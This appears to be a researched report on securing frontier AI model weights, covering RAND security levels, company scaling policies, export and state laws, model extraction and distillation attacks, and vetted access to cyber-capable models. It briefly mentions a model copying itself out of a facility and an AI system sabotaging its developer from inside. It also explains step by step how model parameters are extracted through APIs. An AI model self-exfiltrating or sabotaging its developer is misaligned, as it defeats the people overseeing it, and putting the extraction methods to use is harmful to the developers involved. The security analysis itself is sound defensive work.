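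The physical rules come largely from American facilities for secret intelligence. Visitors enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, there are normally no windows, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.

This facility is much like the sealed room in which earlier writers wanted to confine a superhuman machine, although its designers were mainly concerned with foreign spies. They also count a model that tries to copy itself out of the facility as a kind of insider. They expect many of the same barriers to work against it, but left measures specific to that danger for later versions.

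The design has drawbacks that its authors admit. They are not sure that a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help. No one has a reliable way to detect training data that an enemy has altered to sabotage a model. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and any transfer above the data limit has to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The limit on outgoing data also works only if the weights are much larger than the answers the company needs from them, so a small but dangerous model would require a different defence.

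### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A rival with enough chips may not need the weights if it can learn how the developer made them. Another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), applied the 2024 method to this knowledge. An algorithmic insight is a technique or know-how that makes AI systems significantly better, such as a more efficient way to train them.

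No one can lock an insight in a single place, because it may exist in code, notes, messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. An employee can reveal it in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. Limits on outgoing data don't help, because a technique that fits in two kilobytes would pass through a one-megabit-per-second connection in 16 milliseconds.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors and propose five security levels for insights, matched to the same five classes of attacker. Their main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the knowledge so that few people or systems have all of it. For example, a researcher who improves the training data might not learn how a colleague changed the model's architecture, so a spy who recruited one of them would get only part of the method.

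RAND's lower security levels mostly extend what well-run companies already do. The upper levels could require isolated buildings and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. These restrictions would slow research, because scientists often make progress by hearing about each other's research problems. Some scientists might also leave for a laboratory with fewer rules. RAND calls the challenge "not intractable", but a company whose weights are very hard to steal could still lose its lead if an employee took what they knew to a competitor.

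### Whether any defence can stop a determined state

Some of the experts interviewed for the 2024 report believed that no system could seriously hinder the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A company has to keep its weights in use for months or years while its staff repair machines and update software, so an attacker can wait for one mistake.

Considerable evidence supports this view. Attackers have broken into American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme, both of which had much stronger reasons for secrecy than an AI company. Disconnecting a network does not fully protect it. Researchers have identified 17 families of malware that reached disconnected networks on USB devices, and they suspect that states were behind all of them. One expert told RAND that operators of secret government networks who test their isolation find about 300 unintended connections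 a year. A company's own government may also be able to enter its buildings or compel its staff, a possibility that most of the RAND report's analysis leaves out.

RAND partly agreed. It did not think a company could defend an internet-connected system against such a state with the products available in 2024. But it pointed to the keys that browsers rely on to recognise genuine websites. These keys are in constant use, and the organisations responsible for them keep them in hardware security modules, devices that use a key without revealing it. A similar device for AI would hold the weights and return only answers.

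In 2024, RAND knew of no such device for AI. A module that protects a short key and performs one simple operation is much easier to build than one that holds a terabyte and runs a language model. Even a perfect device would not prevent misuse. In 2011, an attacker obtained fraudulent certificates from the company Comodo by breaking into a reseller's account. An intruder could likewise misuse a model without taking the weights.

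Thiergart and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by taking the most sensitive models out of public use. This answers the objection only for a company willing not to sell its best model, and that company may lose significant revenue to competitors.

Weight security can be worthwhile even if a few states can still defeat it. By RAND's definitions, a leading state can carry out more than 100 ordinary operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. If a company reaches Security Level 4 (SL4), a state that wants its weights probably has to use one of that handful and neglect another target, while criminals and weaker states have little chance. The remaining risk from leading states is therefore no reason to stop short of SL4. In late 2026, the leading companies reportedly stood at or slightly below SL3.

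## Commitments on weight security, and the level reached (2023 to 2026)

AI companies promised to protect their weights before RAND published a scale for measuring that protection. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. They would treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", limit access to employees who needed it for their jobs, and run a programme to detect insider threats. Meta had released Llama 2 three days earlier, but it could still sign because the commitments on weights covered only unreleased ones.

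The commitments did not specify which attackers the companies had to keep out, so a company that could stop amateurs but not a spy agency could reasonably claim to have kept its commitment.

### Security that depends on what a model can do

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a more specific approach, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required the company to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of ability. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted a way to deal with risks that did not yet exist but might appear quickly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

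The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used the term "containment" for measures against both the theft of a model and its escape during internal use. About a year later, in October 2024, the company replaced this with a "security" standard that was mainly about theft.

By spring 2025, each of the three companies had linked its security to particular abilities.

| Framework | Ability | Security it calls for |
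|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | About SL2 |
| | Substantially faster AI research | About SL3 |
| | Full automation of an AI research team's work | About SL4 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own "High" standard, with no RAND level |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Help with weapons for people with basic technical training, or automation of entry-level AI research | ASL-3 |

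OpenAI also said that if a model reached its higher "Critical" level, it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

Google DeepMind asked for only SL2 for weapons-related risks because it was worried about people with few resources, who probably could not steal the weights themselves. But these people could still get the weights if a more capable thief posted them online.

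### Which attackers ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, without having established that the model had reached the threshold.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had shortened the list of attackers that the ASL-3 standard had to stop. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Some critics worried that the excluded group might include people at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models.

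The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic's main fear about weapons was that many people would use a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, than through theft, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. For automated research, it worried about an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.

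Anthropic may be right about which route is more likely, but it could not recall weights that an employee had published, whereas it can block a jailbreak once it learns of it. Few employees are able to leak the weights, which reduces the chance of a leak but not the harm it would do.

ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards despite their similar names. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

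### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. In February 2026, the company separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| If a model can | Anthropic's own plan | Security it recommends for the industry |
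|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Carry out ambitious security research and monitor its own AI development closely | Roughly SL4, plus controls on all insiders, including the chief executive |

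These thresholds date from February. Anthropic had revised the second and third by the time it published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required protection against theft by states for models with the most advanced research abilities. The new version includes SL4 only as a recommendation, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company promised to delay development if it had a significant lead and could not make a strong case that its model was safe, but only while it kept the lead. It also promised to match its competitors if all of them had strong protections.

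Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. The American government had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. Some of the higher requirements might also be impossible for one company to meet, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

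The last reason is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not commit to SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. For SL4, Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while its competitors continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Vinge made much the same argument about safety rules in 1993.

The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now had almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because it promised only to make a good argument and would itself decide what counted as one. The criticism is fair about SL4, but Anthropic still committed to maintaining its existing protections and publishing a risk report every three to six months.

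### What the law requires

In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce briefly brought closed weights under export control. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which would take 100,000 chips about a month at 400 trillion operations a second each. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for those based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

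The rule did not apply to published weights, so a developer might have needed permission to store a file on a foreign server but not to publish it online. A licence requirement also would not stop spies from stealing weights. It could have influenced where companies stored their weights, and the department attached security conditions to some of the exceptions. None of this took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies.

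European law is broader but less precise. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must then adopt measures that meet this goal, but the code does not require any RAND level.

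The code also exempts a closed model if a more capable one is available to download. Stealing the closed model would then add little to what the public already has. But if open models catch up in four to ten months, the exemption could apply to many closed models within a year of release, even if their weights would help a thief find weaknesses in newer models from the same company.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. The state can fine a company that does not follow its own framework, but the company decides how strong its security is. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements.

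Under SB 53, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, which may happen months after the theft. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed national legislation that would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt.

### The level the companies have reached

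No law requires developers to publish their security level, so outsiders have to rely on informal estimates. Thiergart (2025), one of the leaders of the SL5 Task Force, estimated in her May 2025 talk *Security* that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced might have some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind.

In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah noted that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

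Neither company appears to have disputed the rating. Protothema reported that Anthropic called for more investment against advanced state-backed threats and said protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

Anthropic had already admitted much of this in its August risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company said its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. The admission makes the newspaper's report more credible, since a company that cannot stop sophisticated insiders has probably not fully reached SL3. If Thiergart's estimate was also about right,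 the two companies had gained at most one level in 18 months.

A low rating does not mean that anyone has stolen a model, as the *Financial Times* pointed out. The few publicly known cases involve less valuable weights. In October 2022, hackers took an image model from the company NovelAI. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023. In January 2024, a compressed version of an older model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The person who leaked the Mistral model, and presumably the one who leaked LLaMA, had received the file legitimately. Good protection against hackers would not prevent such leaks.

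At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and for details of their defences. Khanna feared that China could wipe out America's lead in AI by stealing one advanced model. He also warned that a hostile group unconnected to any state could use stolen weights to endanger all of humanity.

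The companies did not immediately comment. Even complete answers would cover only the attempts they had noticed.

### Whether SL3 is enough

A company that reached SL3 would exceed both the security Google DeepMind asks for against weapons and hacking risks and the protection against insiders that ASL-3 requires. OpenAI does not specify a RAND level in its framework, so its standard is harder to compare.

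SL3 is not enough to address Khanna's fear about China, and it is below the roughly SL4 protection that both Google DeepMind and Anthropic consider appropriate once AI can automate research. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic says it is plausible that its systems will reach that point as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, so its systems could be able to automate research several months before those improvements are in place.

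SL4 might not be enough either. Anthropic recommends SL4 against attackers backed by "top-tier states", but by RAND's definitions it stops only those states' ordinary operations. A government that believed an American company had automated AI research would have good reason to make stealing the model a top priority, and only SL5 is meant to withstand a top-priority operation.

Thiergart argued that a company would need this protection even if its rival already had an equally good model. The rival might then prefer sabotage to theft, for instance by tampering with training data to make the company's next model slightly worse. If both were using AI to speed up their research, the company might be unable to make up a delay of weeks.

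### The cost in speed, and the case for state help

Rosen said that the measures needed to move beyond SL3, such as isolated networks, would slow model improvement and have a real economic cost, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*.

In 2026, Anthropic built prototypes of isolated environments and ran some of its usual work in them to measure how much productivity it would lose, though it put little effort into the physical security that a real facility would need. In May, it postponed the first phase of this project by four and a half months to concentrate on more ordinary improvements. It doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it was planning to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

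A second project checks that the output leaving Anthropic's servers comes from a particular set of weights. This would make it harder for an intruder to disguise stolen data as a model's answers, and might slow researchers less than isolation would.

A small loss of speed matters in a close race. If isolation made research 20 per cent slower, a company two months ahead of an equally fast competitor would lose its lead in ten months. If the competitor stole the model, the lead would disappear at once. A company that looked only at its own interests might still accept the risk of theft, because isolation would certainly slow it down, while the theft might never happen. It would also suffer only part of the harm from an attack using the stolen model.

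This is a reason for governments to require better security instead of leaving the decision to companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A requirement on every American developer would also weaken the argument that a careful company falls behind, although it would not bind foreign competitors.

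Governments also have resources that companies cannot buy. Rosen wants the government to share its classified assessments of foreign threats and its security expertise with the companies. Thiergart suggested that intelligence agencies test the companies' defences, and that the government reward better security with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations.

She did not think the companies could simply adopt the government's methods. Security clearances take too long, and many of the laboratories' technical staff are not American citizens. Dividing information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would reduce productivity too much. She also doubted that the best engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

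## Copying a model's abilities without stealing its weights (2016 to 2026)

A company whose weights are impossible to steal could still lose much of their value, because it sells the model's answers. Each answer contains a little information about the weights, and often a good deal about how to do the customer's task. Someone who collects enough answers can copy the model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

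People copy a model's abilities from its answers in two ways. Model extraction uses the answers to work out the model's parameters, or to build a copy that gives the same answer to every question. Distillation uses the answers to train another model, which acquires similar abilities but has different weights.

### Working back to the parameters

By 2016, Amazon, Google and other companies let customers train simple prediction models on their servers, and some let customers charge others to use them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a user could reconstruct many of these models from their answers.

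Logistic regression, a common type of model, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a lender's model uses only an applicant's income and debts, so an attacker has to find two weights and a constant. The attacker can convert any probability p back into the total, which is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). If an applicant with no income and no debts gets a probability of 0.5, the total is 0, so the constant is 0. If adding one unit of income raises the probability to 0.731, the total is 1, which is the weight for income. If adding one unit of debt instead lowers it to 0.119, the weight for debt is −2. The attacker has copied the whole model with three queries, and a model with 100 inputs would take 101.

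Tramèr and colleagues tested this on models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied one on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree at the company BigML required a different method and took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per thousand queries, even the longer attack would have cost about $2.

The obvious defence was to return "approve" or "refuse" without the probability. Attackers then needed up to 100 times as many queries, but could still make copies that agreed with the original on more than 99 per cent of inputs. Honest customers would also have lost useful information, since a bank might want an employee to review an applicant with a probability of 51 per cent but not one with 99 per cent.

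Language models are far too large and complicated for this method. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered only the last layer. This layer turns a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while widths are typically a few thousand, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same few thousand patterns. Carlini and colleagues collected more lists of scores than the model's width and found the width by counting the independent patterns, much as a chemist might analyse hundreds of paint colours and find that they were all mixed from three base paints. The patterns also gave them the layer's weights, except for one unknown transformation.

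OpenAI's API showed customers only the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let them raise the scores of tokens they chose. Customers could combine these features to work out the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. Finding the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the whole last layer of the cheaper version would cost $2,000, but did not do so.

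The last layer holds a small share of a model's parameters. In the smallest LLaMA, it would hold about 131 million of 7 billion, or just under 2 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper, but its method estimates how narrow that layer is, which is far too little information to produce a working copy of the model.

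OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. All the possible defences had drawbacks. For example, customers used the adjustable scores to control the form of an answer, and adding random noise to the scores would have made them less useful to everyone.

### Training on the answers

A distiller doesn't need the original weights, or even the same answer to every question. A company that wants its own model (the student) to write programs as well as a competitor's (the teacher) could proceed like this:

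1. Collect a large number of programming tasks.
2. Send them to the teacher and store its answers, including its reasoning if that is visible.
3. Run the programs and discard those that fail.
4. Fine-tune the student on the rest, adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to choose each token the teacher chose.
5. Test the student and collect more examples of whatever it still does badly.

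The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable. A student that attempts a task alone learns only whether it passed, but a worked solution of 2,000 tokens gives it an example to follow at each token. A teacher can also grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude do this for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

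Habits such as dividing a problem into steps or checking a program before submitting it should transfer best, because they appear in nearly every answer the student trains on. Facts should transfer less well, since the student learns little about one drug from an answer about another. The student has to be large and well trained already, or it won't be able to imitate the answers. Distillation therefore lets a developer skip some of the later stages of training but not the earlier ones.

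Anthropic expects distilled models to lose the teacher's safeguards. A student could learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training examples included refusals, but a company collecting working programs has little reason to keep them. The student also does not get the classifiers that run on the teacher's servers.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, after the success of R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories.

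Anthropic published figures for its own models later that month. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to American lawmakers in which Anthropic gave a further count for Alibaba. The September figures below come from accounts of Anthropic's next report by Infobae (*Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto*, 2026) and unwire.hk (*Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發*, 2026).

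| Announced in 2026 | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 24,000 accounts for MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek together |
| | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | |
| | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 accounts, 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
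| | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| | Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The two counts for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the total.

Moonshot and DeepSeek were also accused of using their own customers as a source of tasks. Anthropic said that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Forwarding the requests would have given Moonshot realistic questions as well as good answers, but it also sent customers' private information to another company. According to unwire.hk, the forwarded material included working login details for a body connected to the Russian defence ministry.

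A developer can avoid using the teacher's servers by buying other people's conversations with it. Anthropic said that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought records of conversations with Claude from data suppliers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but Uren describes a large grey market of resellers who provide it to students, professors and programmers there, often at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. The resellers fund part of the discount by selling records of customers' questions and Claude's answers. These customers are real people asking ordinary questions, so their use contains very few signs of copying for a detector to find.

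Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, called the accusations groundless. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that Beijing threatened countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to contain China's AI industry. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to questions when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* appeared in February.

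Critics also pointed out that American developers had trained their models on other people's work. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Distillation also goes in the other direction. According to Tom's Hardware, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the American company Thinking Machines had used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. These points make the accusations harder to present as simple theft, but they don't show that the accusations are false.

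### How much distillation explains

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It has not shown how much the student models improved. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Fox News that the gains were "substantial" but that the company could not measure them precisely. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, treats the size of the benefit as the main question. Answering it properly would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies can do.

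In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI go much further and call distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. Some of their details are puzzling given the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and its predecessor V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1, so it could have helped only with later versions. They also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, which leaves time for some late fine-tuning but little else.

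DeepSeek's February figure is another reason for doubt. If each of the 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 300 million, which is tiny compared with the trillions developers use to train a large model. The figure is not evidence that Claude was the main cause of DeepSeek's early success, although a small set of well-chosen examples can change a model's behaviour, and Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected on its own service. At the same length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens, which could plausibly make a large difference.

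Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China, and argues that rapid Chinese progress looks like evidence against those limits only to people who don't know about distillation. That argument may be right, but it gives the company a reason to prefer a high estimate of how much of the progress came from distillation.

### What the defences cost honest users

Quotas are the simplest defence. Alibaba's activity peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds, which a busy programming application could easily match. A quota low enough to hinder Alibaba would also hinder many legitimate businesses.

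Identity checks make new accounts more expensive to obtain. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, all of which distillers often impersonated. Uren reports that grey-market operators get around even live face checks, sometimes by recruiting real people to complete them. The checks may therefore burden an honest student more than a well-funded company trying to copy a model.

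Detection looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts from customers who share a payment method. Like other logging, this conflicts with privacy. Detectors also make mistakes. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic's classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate use. If that rate applies to individual requests, 100 million legitimate requests could produce up to 100,000 false alarms. Anthropic also bills persistent abusers for blocked queries, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, so a customer wrongly classed as a persistent abuser could pay for blocked queries too.

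Developers can hide the model's reasoning and show only a summary, which deprives distillers of the most useful training material. It also prevents honest programmers from seeing where the model went wrong. Distillers responded by trying to make Claude repeat its reasoning in its answers, and Anthropic now trains its classifiers to recognise these attempts.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could spoil a student model's training, but anyone wrongly suspected would also get worse answers without knowing it. In June, Anthropic said its measures against distillation would be visible to the user, but that Fable 5 would silently give less effective help with work on competing models. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison (2026) believed this was the first time the company had announced hidden interventions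 of this kind.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* claimed that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. The company called this early evidence. The figure is for Claude's reasoning, so distillers may still be collecting ordinary answers, and Anthropic cannot count collection it fails to detect. A 90 per cent cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave about 15 million, almost as many as Anthropic had attributed to three companies together in February.

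The October measures may eventually show how much distillation matters. If Chinese developers depend on it and have lost most of their supply of model outputs, their models should fall further behind the best closed ones, which they now trail by several months. If the gap does not grow, the developers either have other sources or needed Claude less than the agencies believe.

### Slowing a copy down

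At 2,000 tokens an exchange and about four bytes a token, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would take up 1.2 terabytes, not much less than the weights of Kimi K3. A limit on outgoing data cannot stop this transfer, because Anthropic sells the answers. The distillers were also paying customers, and Anthropic says blocking them cost it significant revenue. That gives a less careful provider a reason not to look hard for distillers.

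A provider can at least make copying slower. At three million exchanges a day, a distiller would collect 151 million in about 50 days. At a tenth of that rate, it would need 500 days, by which time the teacher would probably be out of date. The delay matters most just after a release, when the teacher's lead is greatest. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's launch.

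Shevlane had listed query limits among the controls that structured access needs to guard against copying. These limits work reasonably well against someone with a few accounts, but much less well against a company that can buy thousands of accounts or strangers' conversations with the model. Uren thought the US government's short-lived export controls on Fable and Mythos would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they kept everyone from using the models. A developer that wants to do more than delay copying has to sell its model to fewer people.

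## The most capable models go to approved users first (2026)

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from almost all of its customers because it was worried about hackers rather than distillers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

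Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before criminals had a similar model. It promised them up to $100 million of free use. It did not plan to ever offer Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to offer equally capable models once it had filters that could block their most dangerous answers.

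Under this arrangement, called vetted access, the developer gives a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users it has approved. OpenAI had approved GPT-3's customers in 2020, but mostly examined what each application would do. In 2026, developers also wanted to know who the users were and how well they protected their own computers.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

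Classifiers check every request to Fable 5. If a request concerns hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 was effectively as good as Mythos 5. Anthropic lifted the hacking filters for approved security teams. For selected biologists, it planned to lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the hacking filters, so that each group got only the abilities its work required.

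The biology filter was especially broad. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, its models were better than specialised ones at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Gene therapists use such viruses to deliver treatments, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology questions, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8.

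A week earlier, Anthropic had said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. It described the challenge as making them both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were strong, but Anthropic admitted that they were not precise and that it had accepted overly broad filters to release the model sooner.

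Anthropic kept this arrangement for later versions. Its 1 September *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of one model. At first, only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

Other developers did much the same. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a strategy the leading laboratories were converging on. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. It gave a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities and released a public version that refuses advanced requests.

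Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model at the end of September. Companies may restrict a launch because they are short of computing power rather than for safety. Anthropic, for example, included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks at first because it expected high demand and was unsure of its capacity.

### Stages without smaller models

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, everyone got a weaker model until the final stage. Anthropic's stages differed in who could use the model and what the filters allowed.

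| 2026 | Who gained access | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, with filters |
| 21 August | Businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | The results of security scans by Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Organisations and individuals who pass the vetting | Mythos 5.1, with filters that depend on their work |

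The public waited nine weeks for a filtered model of this class, and security professionals waited six months for a general way to apply for an unfiltered or less filtered one. A novelist who started using Fable 5 in June got almost everything Mythos 5 could do, because her requests would rarely trigger a classifier, while a virologist would have been given Opus 4.8 instead for much of the working day. Restricting a model this way affects far fewer people than limiting its size did, but it most affects experts in the restricted subjects, including those who defend against attacks.

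In August, Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5 available through its Claude Security product, without giving customers direct access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), direct access poses the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Customers choose code to scan and receive a list of flaws with suggested corrections, but they cannot ask Mythos for a program that exploits those flaws. Anthropic intends the product for code the customer owns. If someone managed to scan another company's code, the list of flaws alone would help them start an attack.

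Anthropic required its safeguards to reliably prevent misuse before general release. Outside testers tried to break them, but Anthropic decided when the safeguards were good enough.

### How Anthropic vets its users

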